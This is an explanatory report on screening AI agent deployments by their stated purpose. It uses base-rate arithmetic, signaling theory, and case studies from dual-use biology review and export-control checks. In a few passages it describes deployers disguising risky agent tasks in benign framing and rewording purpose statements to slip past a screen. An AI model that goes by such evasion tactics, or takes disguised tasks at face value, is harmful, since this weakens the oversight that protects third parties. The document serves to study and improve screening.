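# Can the danger of an AI agent deployment be assessed from its stated purpose?

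## What a stated purpose is and how to test whether it predicts harm

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with limited human direction. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its task, tools and permissions. The stated purpose is the deployer's account of what the agent is for, such as "customer support for an online shop" or "testing our own network for weaknesses". Regulators, suppliers of AI models and online marketplaces all use stated purposes to decide which agents to let through and which to hold back. A stated purpose is easy to ask for and understand, but testing how well it predicts harm takes some arithmetic and more data than most screening programmes have.

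### What a deployment consists of

Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text that takes instructions in ordinary language. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a step, software around it called the harness turns the plan into an action and returns the outcome, and the model plans again. Another layer of software, the scaffold, connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a company database. The deployer decides which tools to connect, what the agent may do with each, and which steps a person must approve.

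Two deployments with the same purpose can differ greatly in these choices. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, describes a software engineering agent in four configurations. They range from an agent that can list the files in a directory but needs approval to read any of them, to one that browses the web, writes code and releases new features on its own. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues more generally that deployment combines a model's capability with real authority, in the form of live accounts and permissions, so configuration can account for a large share of the risk. That argument is hard to dispute, though it rests on an illustrative set-up and not on measured incidents.

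Purpose is one of many considerations in IMDA's advice to organisations, which lists "domain and use case" among ten risk factors. Others include the agent's access to sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and how easily someone could undo what it does. One of IMDA's case studies shows why these factors help. Dayos, an automation company, replaced its internal IT help desk with an agent. The agent's purpose, handling IT requests, was stated honestly but covered requests with different levels of risk. Dayos scored each type of request for the severity of a mistake, its reversibility and the feasibility of human review. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, alone. For another 30%, it may diagnose the fault, but an engineer must approve the fix. It may not touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

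Employers like Dayos ask about purpose before they approve a project. Regulators ask because legal duties can depend on the answer, as under the EU AI Act, which defines the term "intended purpose". Marketplaces collect descriptions from sellers and show them to buyers. Model providers ask when someone requests access, and they vary widely in how they use the answer.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud company, sells access to other firms' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, first-time users of models from the AI company Anthropic must give a company name, a website, an industry, whether the users are internal or external, and a description of the use of up to 8,192 characters. AWS then grants access "immediately", and one technical route to the same models requires no form. Immediate access leaves no time for a person to read the form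 first, though someone could later compare the customer's conduct with what it says. OpenAI asks for more where the stakes are higher. According to *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for its most capable cybersecurity models, applicants must provide identification as well as a professional use case, and OpenAI concedes that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

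### Four ways a benign statement can precede harm

Harm can follow a harmless-sounding purpose by quite different routes, and a liar is involved in only some of them.

*Misdescription* is a false statement about who will use something, what it does or what it is for. For example, an applicant might tell a model provider that an agent will answer customers' questions for a furniture shop, when the shop doesn't exist and the agent messages pensioners, pretending to be their bank.

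*Benign framing* means describing a risky task in harmless terms or giving a harmless reason for it, whether or not the reason is true. For example, a deployer asks an agent to "check that staff passwords are strong enough", and the agent tries thousands of passwords on a company's login page. A security consultant under contract might write that request, but so might someone trying to break into the company's accounts. When the reason is false, benign framing overlaps with misdescription, but a reviewer who reads only the request cannot tell whether the reason is true.

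*Unintended harm* comes from an activity whose stated purpose was honest and benign. For example, an accountant might ask an agent to remove duplicate entries from a client database, and the agent might delete the payroll records for two hundred people because their names appear twice.

*Change of use* happens when an agent is approved for one use and later put to another that the deployer did not declare. For example, a personnel department gets approval for an agent after truthfully stating that it will summarise job applications. Six months later, a manager who is short of time lets the agent reject candidates.

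A better lie detector would help with misdescription, and with benign framing when the stated reason is false. It would not help with the accountant, who told the truth, or the personnel department, which had not yet thought of the later use.

### Counting misses and false alarms

Suppose a screening programme (screening means deciding whether to allow, refuse or restrict something before it starts) reads stated purposes and flags the suspicious ones. Judging it requires four quantities. The base rate is the share of all cases that are in fact harmful. A miss is a harmful case that the screen passes, and a false alarm is a harmless case that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are right:

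precision = harmful cases flagged ÷ (harmful cases flagged + harmless cases flagged)

With base rate *b*, a share *d* of harmful cases flagged and a share *f* of harmless cases flagged, the same formula reads

precision = *db* ÷ (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

In an invented example, 20 of 10,000 deployments are harmful, and a fairly good screen flags 70% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. It catches 14 harmful deployments, misses 6, and raises 499 false alarms among the 9,980 harmless ones. Of its 513 flags, 14 are correct, a precision of 2.7%.

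The screen is still useful. A flagged deployment is about fourteen times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random, and a passed one is about a third as likely. A reviewer with time to examine 513 deployments more closely should therefore start with the flagged ones. But a reviewer who treated every flag as proof of harm would treat 499 deployers unfairly in order to stop 14. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the screen is correct about 95% of the time, while approving every deployment would be correct 99.8% of the time.

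The screen's low precision comes mostly from the low base rate. If 1,000 of the 10,000 deployments were harmful, the same screen would reach a precision of 61%. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined a very similar case, the use of lie-detector tests on security agency staff. The Council imagined 10,000 employees, 20 of them serious security violators, and a test more accurate than any polygraph was likely to be in practice. If the test were set to catch 16 of the 20, it would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. The Council found that the base rate affected the ratio of false to true positives far more than the test's accuracy or threshold did. It also pointed out that, for a test of given accuracy, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

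But harmful applicants can adapt to the screen, while harmless ones don't need to. Suppose the 20 harmful deployers learn which phrases get flagged and reword their statements, so that the screen flags only 10% of them.

| | Original statements | After rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 14 | 2 |
| Harmful, passed (misses) | 6 | 18 |
| Harmless, flagged (false alarms) | 499 | 499 |
| Precision | 2.7% | 0.4% |
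| Harmful share of all passed cases | 0.06% | 0.19% |

The screen burdens honest deployers exactly as much as before and misses 18 of the 20 harmful deployments. The last row shows that 0.19% of the deployments that pass the reworded screen are harmful, compared with 0.20% of all deployments before screening. A pass is now almost no evidence of safety, and an organisation that relaxes its other precautions because a deployment "went through review" is worse off than one with no review. The Council warned of the same false sense of security with polygraphs.

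People reword a stated purpose when they mean harm or have something to hide. The accountant in the earlier example has no reason to, because the stated purpose is true and already sounds harmless. A screen based only on stated purposes should flag deployments that cause harm by accident about as often as harmless ones, 5% of the time in the example, unless the declared task is itself risky. The example's 70% detection rate is therefore too high if many of the harms are accidents.

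### Why a statement that costs nothing is weak evidence

How much applicants will distort their statements depends on what they want from the reviewer. Economists call messages "cheap talk" when neither sending them nor what they say directly changes anyone's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the founding model, in which a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The more closely their preferences agree, the more the receiver can learn from the message.

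A stated purpose is least informative when the sender wants approval whatever the facts. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, gives this as an example in which no message carries any information in equilibrium, that is, once both sides have adjusted to each other. Suppose that reviewers approved "customer support" more readily than "bulk messaging". Every deployer who wanted approval whatever the facts would write "customer support". Reviewers would notice that the phrase no longer distinguished one deployer from another, and would fall back on the base rate.

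Most deployers, however, share some of the reviewer's goals. A shop doesn't want its support agent to insult customers or leak their addresses either, so the reviewer can learn something from its stated purpose. Wolitzky's version of the Crawford–Sobel model shows how much. Suppose the right level of access for an agent lies between 0 and 1, with all levels equally likely, and only the deployer knows it. The reviewer wants to grant exactly that level, while the deployer wants 0.1 more. The reviewer can't rely on exact figures, because every deployer would overstate. But deployers can still truthfully report one of two broad categories. Those whose agents need less than 0.3 say "low" and receive 0.15, the average for that group; the rest say "high" and receive 0.65, the average for theirs. A deployer at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is midway between the two grants, so no deployer gains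 by misreporting its category. If deployers want 0.25 more instead of 0.1, the reviewer can't learn even the category.

A stated purpose can therefore be quite good for sorting honest deployers into broad groups, which helps in deciding what advice or safeguards they need. It works worst for telling honest deployers from hostile ones, which is what people most often want to use it for.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, argued that education can inform an employer about a worker's ability even if it teaches nothing, but only if it costs less able workers more. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers would net only 0.5 by getting the education, so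 they take the wage of 1 instead. More productive workers net 1.25 with the education, so they get it. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. A stated purpose has this problem, because a fraudster can type "customer support for a furniture shop" as easily as a furniture shop can.

Writing used to take time, and recent evidence from hiring suggests that much of its value as evidence depended on that. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, an online labour market. Before LLMs were in common use, applicants who tailored their proposals closely to the job put in more effort and were more likely to finish the work successfully. Employers favoured these proposals, and one standard deviation more tailoring improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding $26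 less. After LLMs made tailoring nearly effortless, it no longer predicted successful completion. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that after a large labour platform introduced an AI writing tool, the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers turned to applicants' work histories instead. Both papers concern ability, not malice, so they are only an analogy for agent screening. Still, a long, specific and plausible account of an agent's purpose was once mild evidence of a real project, and any applicant can now generate one in seconds.

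Access programmes can make it expensive to lie about a purpose. Under OpenAI's terms for trusted access to its cyber models, a customer must indemnify OpenAI against third parties' claims arising from use that breaks the terms, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. An honest firm expects to pay little or nothing under such a clause, while a firm planning misuse faces a potentially large bill. This creates the difference in cost that Spence's argument requires, provided that OpenAI can identify the customer, notice the misuse and collect the money. A criminal behind a shell company may fear none of those things. Concern for reputation can also discourage misuse by established firms that apply repeatedly, though Spence built his model for people who enter the market too rarely to have a reputation.

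### Why programmes seldom know their own accuracy

The worked example counts all 20 harmful deployments, but no real programme would know about every one. A programme that tried to fill in the table from its own records would have trouble with nearly every row.

Refused deployments never run, so nobody finds out what they would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting it while advising a company that made very small loans. If a loan officer approved an applicant whom the AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right. There was no such record if the officer refused an applicant whom the system would have approved, because no loan was made. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research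 in which tests of lending algorithms on approved applicants misrepresented their accuracy for applicants as a whole. In agent screening, if a programme refuses all 513 flagged deployments, someone could claim that it prevented 513 harms, and nobody could use its records to show that 499 of the refusals were false alarms.

The deployments that pass do run, but inspectors seldom check a random sample of them. Medical researchers have long known this problem as verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) treats as a close relative of the selective labels problem. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer, where doctors recommend a biopsy to men whose blood test is above a threshold and so know little about cancer in men below it. According to *Missing values and inconclusive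 results in diagnostic studies*, leaving out the unverified cases makes a test look better at detecting disease than it is, and worse at ruling it out in healthy people.

The same thing would happen to the screen in the example. Suppose inspectors investigate all 513 flagged deployments and find the 14 harmful ones. They also investigate a random 1% of the 9,487 that passed, or about 95 deployments, which gives them about a 6% chance of finding any of the 6 harmful ones the screen missed. They would most likely report 14 harmful deployments, all of them flagged, and a detection rate of 100%. Raising the sample to 10% would mean nearly 950 inspections, and they would still be slightly more likely than not to find no misses. Statistical corrections for verification bias exist, but the same paper on prostate tests concludes that they are inadequate when there are few misses.

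Even with perfect records, the rarity of harmful deployments would make a screen's detection rate hard to estimate. If there were 20 harmful deployments and the screen had flagged 14, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 48% to 85%, which is too wide to show whether the screen is mediocre or good. The base rate is also hard to estimate. The National Research Council noted that nobody ever knows it for certain in a screening setting, and that rough bounds are the best available.

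A randomised trial partly solves this problem. D'Amour explains a method, due to Ben-Michael and colleagues, for measuring whether AI advice improves human decisions when refused cases have no outcomes. The trial assigns cases at random to decision-makers with or without the advice. Both groups then receive about the same share of bad cases, so if one group lets fewer of them through, it must have stopped more, and nobody needs to know what the refused cases would have done. The same design would work for stated purposes. Half the reviewers would see the full application, the other half would see everything except the purpose, and the trial would compare the harm done by the deployments each half approved. The programme would have to monitor what approved deployments actually do, and do so well enough to observe harm reliably. It would also have to be large. With 10,000 applications and 20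 harmful ones, each half of the trial would see about 10 harmful applications, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of two or three misses between them.

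## Dual-use research: reviewing proposals whose aims are legitimate

In 2001, scientists in Australia published the results of a pest control experiment. Mice periodically overrun Australian farmland, and the scientists hoped to make them infertile with a modified form of mousepox, a virus that infects mice but not people. The modified virus killed mice instead, including some that had been vaccinated against mousepox. The paper alarmed people far outside pest control because mousepox is related to smallpox. *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, covers one article that raised the fear that terrorists might try to alter smallpox in a similar way.

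If asked what their project was for, the scientists would have given a true and harmless answer. But the work was dual-use, meaning it could be used for both beneficial and harmful ends, and people feared that readers of the paper, who had never submitted a proposal for review, might use it to cause harm. Research funders have had 25 years since then to find better questions than what a project is for, and their experience shows how much review can achieve when nearly every applicant is honest.

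### Asking about the pathogen and the likely result

Reviewers in the United States have mostly asked which pathogen or toxin a project uses and what results they can reasonably anticipate. Under a 2014 policy, an institution with federal funding had to set up a review committee if it worked with any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins. The committee considered whether the experiments might have certain effects, such as making a pathogen more harmful. If the work met the definition of "dual use research of concern", the researcher had to write a plan to reduce the risk.

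In 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added another review stage for a narrower group of projects, those that reviewers reasonably anticipated would create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". This is roughly a pathogen that could already cause a pandemic and that scientists have made more transmissible or more harmful. Funding agencies were supposed to refer such proposals to a department-level review group. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that these policies mostly did not cover privately funded research.

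Reviewers presume that applicants' aims are legitimate and do not test whether they are lying about them. This is reasonable because the applicants are scientists at known institutions, most of them intend to publish their findings, and other scientists examine their proposals for merit. Someone planning an attack has little reason to go through all that. The stated purpose still matters, mainly because it helps reviewers judge the benefits. If a project might lead to a vaccine, they can weigh that against the danger of the experiments.

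Both questions would have missed the mousepox experiment. Mousepox was not one of the 15 pathogens and toxins on the 2014 list. A rule based on reasonable anticipation catches only dangers that somebody foresees, and the scientists did not expect the modified virus to kill vaccinated mice. If a committee had asked them what result they anticipated, they would have said infertile mice.

### How far experienced reviewers agree

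When a review asks about results, it relies less on the applicant's honesty and more on the reviewer's judgement. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, measured how much that judgement varies. They chose four past projects from iGEM, an annual competition in which teams, typically of undergraduates, spend a summer on a synthetic biology project. All four had raised some concern, and the researchers expected reviewers to assess them differently. They condensed each project into a packet of four to eight pages from a safety form in which the team had assessed its own work, so the reviewers still relied on the applicants' account of what they were doing.

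The participants were 18 experienced reviewers of dual-use research and 49 students who had recently taken part in iGEM. Each could assess up to four projects, and 8 to 11 reviewers and 27 to 30 students assessed each project. They answered questions, adapted from US government guidance, about what harm the project might do, how likely it was and what benefits might offset it. They then rated the overall risk from 1 to 5 and considered eight possible measures, from managing how the team communicated its results to stopping the project.

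The experts' ratings of two of the four projects spanned four of the five points on the scale. There was no statistically significant difference between the average ratings of three of the projects. The experts' ratings varied as much as the students'. Before seeing any project, the experts had estimated how much of today's synthetic biology could be dual-use research of concern. Although they had the government's definition in front of them, their answers ranged from 3% to 100%.

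The experts also disagreed about remedies. Two experts who assessed the same project agreed on about 60% of the eight possible measures, on average. Experts endorsed an average of 2.4 measures, and two people picking at random at that rate would agree on almost as many, about 58%, mostly because both would leave the same measure out. Agreement was 81% on whether to modify or stop a project, which few experts wanted to do, and 53% on the six milder measures.

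These differences could determine whether a project goes ahead. Two of the eight experts who assessed a project called "Insect vectors" would have stopped it. US policy required review committees to have at least five members, and Greene and colleagues calculated that a committee of five drawn at random from similar experts would have a 24% chance of including nobody who wanted to stop the project. For a project involving the drug psilocybin, which one expert in eight would have stopped, the chance was 51%. These estimates are rough because each is based on only eight opinions, but they suggest that the same proposal could face a serious objection at one university and none at another. In a committee with no objector, discussion would tend to strengthen the view that the members already shared.

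Real committees probably vary less than this. Their members can pool what they know and question the applicant, whereas several participants in the study complained that they had too little information. The choice of projects also exaggerated the disagreement. iGEM's rules exclude the most obviously dangerous work, and the researchers deliberately looked for cases that were neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. US policy would not have required a formal review of any of the four. The findings therefore apply best to borderline proposals that no list covers, where a committee's judgement matters most. The data are from 2021, before the two most recent policy changes, although the government's advice on assessing risk changed little between 2014 and 2024.

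The study measured agreement rather than accuracy because nobody knows the right answers (the researchers say they "lack ground truth"). Disagreement can still reveal mistakes. Six of the eight experts wanted "Insect vectors" to continue and two wanted to stop it, so at least two were wrong, unless they agreed on the facts and differed only in how much risk they would accept. Even when the experts agreed, as they did that two of the projects should continue, they could all have been wrong. A panel that read the mousepox proposal in the 1990s might well have agreed that it was harmless.

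A longer form would not necessarily help. The students rated each project after reading about it and again after answering all the questions about possible harms and benefits, and on average their ratings did not change. The researchers were more hopeful about other changes, such as asking reviewers to specify what harm they imagine and how it would happen. Two reviewers who both write "4" may be worried about different things, one of which the applicant may be able to rule out in an email.

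### Why the official figures give no error rate

The best public figures on how often the system as a whole goes wrong come from GAO. Officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, told GAO that the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed pathogens and toxins between December 2017 and June 2024. By July 2025, NIH had referred four projects for the department-level review of enhanced pathogens. Researchers changed or removed parts of three to make them acceptable for funding, and HHS did not fund the fourth.

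The two figures describe different populations, so dividing the second by the first does not show what fraction of risky projects NIH considered worth a closer look. The 200 to 300 projects are counted because of the pathogen or toxin they use, and the four because of what reviewers thought the experiments might produce. The larger group can include work on a listed toxin that has no prospect of enhancing anything, and it can leave out work that enhances an unlisted virus. The annual figures probably also count many projects more than once, since research grants usually run for several years.

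The count of four referrals also leaves out some proposals that review changed. At the NIH institute that funds most research on infectious disease, a committee decides which proposals need department-level review. It then tells those researchers they can go ahead with that review, modify or remove the work in question, or submit a new proposal. If a researcher removes the worrying experiment at this point, the proposal isn't counted among the four, even though the review has arguably served its purpose.

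The main problem with the figures is that they don't include outcomes, and better counts would not fix that. As with refused deployments, nobody knows what the unfunded project, or the original versions of the three modified ones, would have led to. The approved projects did run, but serious harm from such research is so rare that even a poor review system might avoid it by luck, so its absence reveals little about the accuracy of the review. GAO found no source that identified an accident, illness or outbreak that had definitely resulted from this kind of research, though some sources raised the possibility that COVID-19 had.

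Officials at the Food and Drug Administration told the auditors that they had never refused funding or approval to a pathogen project because of its risks. This could be because the agency's scientists propose only safe work, because they fix problems before anyone has to refuse, or because the reviewers are too lenient, and the lack of refusals alone doesn't show which.

GAO recommended that HHS publish more about the outcomes of its reviews and the steps researchers take to reduce risk. HHS agencies already share some of this information with the White House, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed. Publication would let outsiders see whether agencies treat similar proposals alike, which would be an improvement given the disagreements among experts, though it would not show whether the decisions were right.

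### EcoHealth Alliance and the late report

When reviewers are unsure what an experiment will produce, they can approve it on condition that the researchers report certain results. NIH did this with a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research organisation that studied which bat coronaviruses might be able to infect people. Some of the work took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and involved modified viruses. In January 2023, the HHS inspector general published a report on NIH's oversight of EcoHealth's funding.

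NIH could have referred the research for department-level review but chose not to, because its staff did not reasonably anticipate that the work would create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. In case they were wrong, they added a grant condition requiring EcoHealth to stop experiments with any modified virus that grew better than the original by more than a set amount, and to tell NIH immediately. This was a sensible precaution because it depended on a laboratory measurement and would apply however honest the purpose and however reasonable the forecast.

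According to the auditors, NIH learned that virus growth had passed the limit only from a progress report that arrived nearly two years late. NIH had not pursued the missing report and had given EcoHealth little guidance on complying with the condition. The auditors concluded that NIH had missed opportunities to oversee the research more effectively.

EcoHealth disputed this account. It said that it had tried to submit the report on time in 2019 but was locked out by NIH's online system, and that it had described the relevant results in its 2018 annual report without anyone at NIH objecting. NIH either had the results in 2018 and did not act on them, as EcoHealth claims, or did not have them until 2021, as the auditors say. The safeguard failed either way, because the condition was meant to have an official decide promptly whether the experiments should continue, and no official did.

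The audit concerned the management of grants. It did not settle where COVID-19 came from, which remains disputed, and the lessons for reviewers do not depend on the answer. EcoHealth had told NIH what it wanted to study, so checking its stated purpose more closely would have made no difference. Someone outside the project needed to look at the results in time to act on them, but the condition relied on the grantee to report a problem.

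### The suspensions of 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to write a stricter policy. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger trait, and most of it carries no risk of a pandemic. In June, NIH sent its grantees a notice that defined the dangerous kind as research that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or easier to spread. NIH said it would end support for such work in "countries of concern" and in other foreign countries without adequate oversight, and suspend support everywhere else until the new policy took effect.

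NIH again relied on researchers to report their own work. According to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'*, grantees had until June 30, less than two weeks, to report any activities that met the definition, including collaborations NIH did not fund. NIH identified 40 projects as potentially dangerous and flagged another 172.

About half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, according to *Why the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Researchers objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. They also complained that NIH had halted antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen.

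The researchers were saying, in effect, that many of the 40 flags were false alarms. Their argument about tuberculosis is persuasive on pandemics but weaker for any project that deals with drug resistance, because there the treatment is what might stop working. The researchers also want their funding back, so their assessment is not neutral. Still, the broad definition made some false alarms almost certain. Scientists often alter a bacterium or virus to find out which of its features matter, and a reviewer who asks only whether a change *could* make it more harmful will stop a lot of ordinary medical research.

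### The policy of July 2026

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came a year later and moves from lists of pathogens to a broader assessment of risk. Federal agencies may not fund research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, if the research could have serious consequences for society. Only the word "seeks" refers to the researcher's purpose. A project with a good purpose is still ineligible if it achieves one of the outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, and could have such consequences. The policy also restricts research abroad, and agencies may not fund work in countries of concern at all.

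Some research that is not banned outright falls into a category called potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies can fund after an outside review. The lead researcher on each proposal must first attest in writing whether the work falls into the banned category or this one. An official at the researcher's institution then certifies that the application is accurate. The funding agency reads the attestations and looks for risky projects that the researchers failed to identify. If the agency is considering a potentially dangerous project, the researcher and a committee at the institution must write a full assessment of its risks and benefits, with a plan that includes changes to the experiments to prevent a prohibited outcome. A single independent board reviews these documents for all the agencies and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.

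The board is not fully independent, because the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts. But its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it will see proposals from every agency, which should reduce inconsistency between committees. The board also makes it harder for an agency to decide alone that a borderline project needs no further review, as NIH did with EcoHealth.

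The policy handles the mousepox experiment better than the old list does. It covers pathogens that harm animals and counts the spread of dangerous information as a serious consequence. But the scientists could probably still have attested truthfully that their proposal was safe, because a project counts as potentially dangerous if experts would expect one of the outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they would consider it possible but highly unlikely. Once the vaccinated mice died, however, the policy would have required the scientists to consider whether their work now met the definition of dangerous research. If it might, they would have had to stop immediately and notify their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours.

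That rule has the same weakness as the condition on EcoHealth's grant, because the researchers themselves must notice the result and report it. The policy strengthens the rule by penalizing researchers and institutions that fail to report, who can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for new life sciences funding for up to five years. Recipients must also confirm that their compliance affects the government's decision to pay them, which makes it easier to sue them over a false statement. Because a false attestation could cost them far more than a true one, it is somewhat better evidence than a statement that carries no penalty for being false.

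But the penalties also apply to honest mistakes. A researcher can lose funding for failing "to recognize and report" a dangerous result that nobody anticipated. Cautious researchers might therefore declare borderline proposals potentially dangerous, and if many did so, the board would spend its time on harmless projects. Others might avoid the subject. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said in the article on Huxiu that she expected the policy to discourage infectious disease research in general. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of risky experiments, thought the policy could prove too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it.

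The most promising new element is an audit in which the board may, each year, randomly select up to 25% of negative attestations (researchers' declarations that a project is not dangerous) and check them for compliance. In the earlier example, inspecting a random 1% of the deployments that passed the screen gave about a 6% chance of finding at least one dangerous deployment that the screen had missed. Inspecting 25% would raise that chance to about 82%.

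Two things could keep the audit from working that well. The words "may" and "up to" allow the board to check very few attestations, or none. The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise harmful cases, but experts in the iGEM study could give almost opposite ratings to the same information. If an auditor disagrees with a researcher's attestation, either might have misjudged the risk, or the definition might be too vague for either to be clearly wrong. To learn which, the board could have several auditors assess the same attestations separately and see how often they agree. It could also follow a sample of the projects to see what the experiments produced.

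Vagueness was a common complaint when the policy came out. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who favour tighter regulation feared that its wording would make the rules harder to understand. ASM, the professional society for microbiologists, objected to the breadth of the banned categories. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safe facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research to detect, prevent, and treat illness". His point is that refusing a project can also do harm. If a refusal delays a treatment, no one will trace the delay to it.

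Much depends on guidance that agencies still had to write. The policy, dated July 20, 2026, gave them 90 days to establish the board (until October 18) and 120 days to publish their guidance (until November 17), though another passage allows 180 days for the guidance. NIH explained in a notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that the suspensions would end only when both were in place. In *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries as late as November 16, Harvard Medical School still listed the flagged projects as paused and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. By mid-November, the suspended researchers had been waiting about 17 months to find out whether their projects were dangerous. It is unconfirmed whether the board and the guidance were in place by early December.

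## Export controls: comparing the declared end use with what inspectors find

Reviewers of research proposals can usually presume that applicants are honest, but export officials expect some of the purposes they read to be false. A company in China that wants computer chips restricted by the United States can pay a middleman in another country to buy them and claim to be the user. Export officials can send somebody to the buyer's address to look for the goods, which most people who review forms can't do.

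### From the declaration to the visit

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls US exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. An exporter who applies for a licence declares who will receive the item (the end user) and what that user will do with it (the end use). Sellers may also ask the customer to sign a certificate naming the end user. A front company's paperwork can look much like a real factory's.

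BIS can test a declaration with an end-use check, usually a visit, in which officials check whether the recipient is genuine and uses the item as declared. Officials make some checks before BIS decides on a licence (pre-licence checks) and others after the goods arrive (post-shipment verifications). A pre-licence check can stop a sensitive item from reaching the wrong recipient, but the official has no item to inspect yet and can establish little more than whether the company exists and looks like a business that would need it. After shipment, the official can ask to see the item. If it is gone, the check is too late to stop that diversion and can only help prevent later ones.

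The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) explains the three ratings a check can receive. *Favorable* means the end user is complying fully with the licence and the regulations. *Unfavorable* means the officer found signs of a violation, such as unauthorised use or diversion. *Unverified* means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the end user would not cooperate, or because the officer could not find the business or learn what had happened to the item. Without this third rating, officers would have to record an incomplete check as either favorable or unfavorable.

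Almost all the checks come after shipment. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries that year, and only 54 of them were pre-licence checks. It processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, which mostly overlaps with fiscal 2025, so it made roughly one pre-licence check for every 560 applications. BIS also vets applicants in other ways. For example, its staff keep an internal watch list and look harder at applications that involve anyone on it. But a watch list works best against companies with a record, and a front company may be only a few weeks old.

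Visits are scarce partly because arranging them with embassies and foreign governments takes time, and BIS has few people abroad to make them. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, 11 export control officers and one analyst were responsible for most of them. BIS also checks some controlled exports that need no licence, and for those it has no application to delay until after a visit.

### What auditors found in the Russia and Belarus checks

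When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States imposed strict controls on dual-use exports to Russia and its ally Belarus. BIS refuses licences to send the restricted items there, so the main danger is that a buyer in a third country declares itself the end user and then sends the goods on to either country. The inspector general's staff examined how well BIS looked for such buyers in fiscal 2022 and 2023, when BIS officers made 676 checks that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus.

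| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both years | 544 (80%) | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) | 676 |

BIS told the auditors that almost 20% of these checks were unfavorable or unverified, and that this showed the checks were effective. The visits did turn up problems that nobody would have found by rereading the declarations. But officers could not complete most of the checks in that 20%. Unfavorable results rose from about 1% of checks in the first year to 7% in the second, which could mean that diversion increased, that BIS chose its targets better, or that officers learned what to look for.

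The auditors' main concerns included how BIS chose its targets. Eight specialists selected the shipments. BIS had written guidelines on which transactions carried a high risk, but most of the specialists did not mention using them, and one was not familiar with them. One specialist searched for transactions 12 months old, and another went back up to five years. None carried out a risk assessment or kept records of the analysis behind their choices. They searched millions of shipping records manually and with spreadsheets, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". Whether a suspicious buyer received a visit could therefore depend on which specialist covered the region.

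The auditors then examined the files of all 132 checks that officers had rated unfavorable or unverified, and of 25 rated favorable. In 111 of the 157 files, the case system lacked shipping records or other evidence, such as photographs. When the auditors asked, the specialists supplied more documents for 79 of these, but for seven checks they could find nothing, not even the officer's report of the trip. Supervisors, who assign the final ratings, sometimes did so without seeing the evidence.

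BIS was also slow to act on what its officers found. It told the auditors that a company with an unverified check should go on the internal watch list within days. Specialists added 26 of the 94 promptly and 53 after a delay of at least two months, in one case nearly two years. They had not added the other 15. They made 19 of the additions only after the auditors had asked about them. Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had not led to the preliminary investigation that BIS's rules require.

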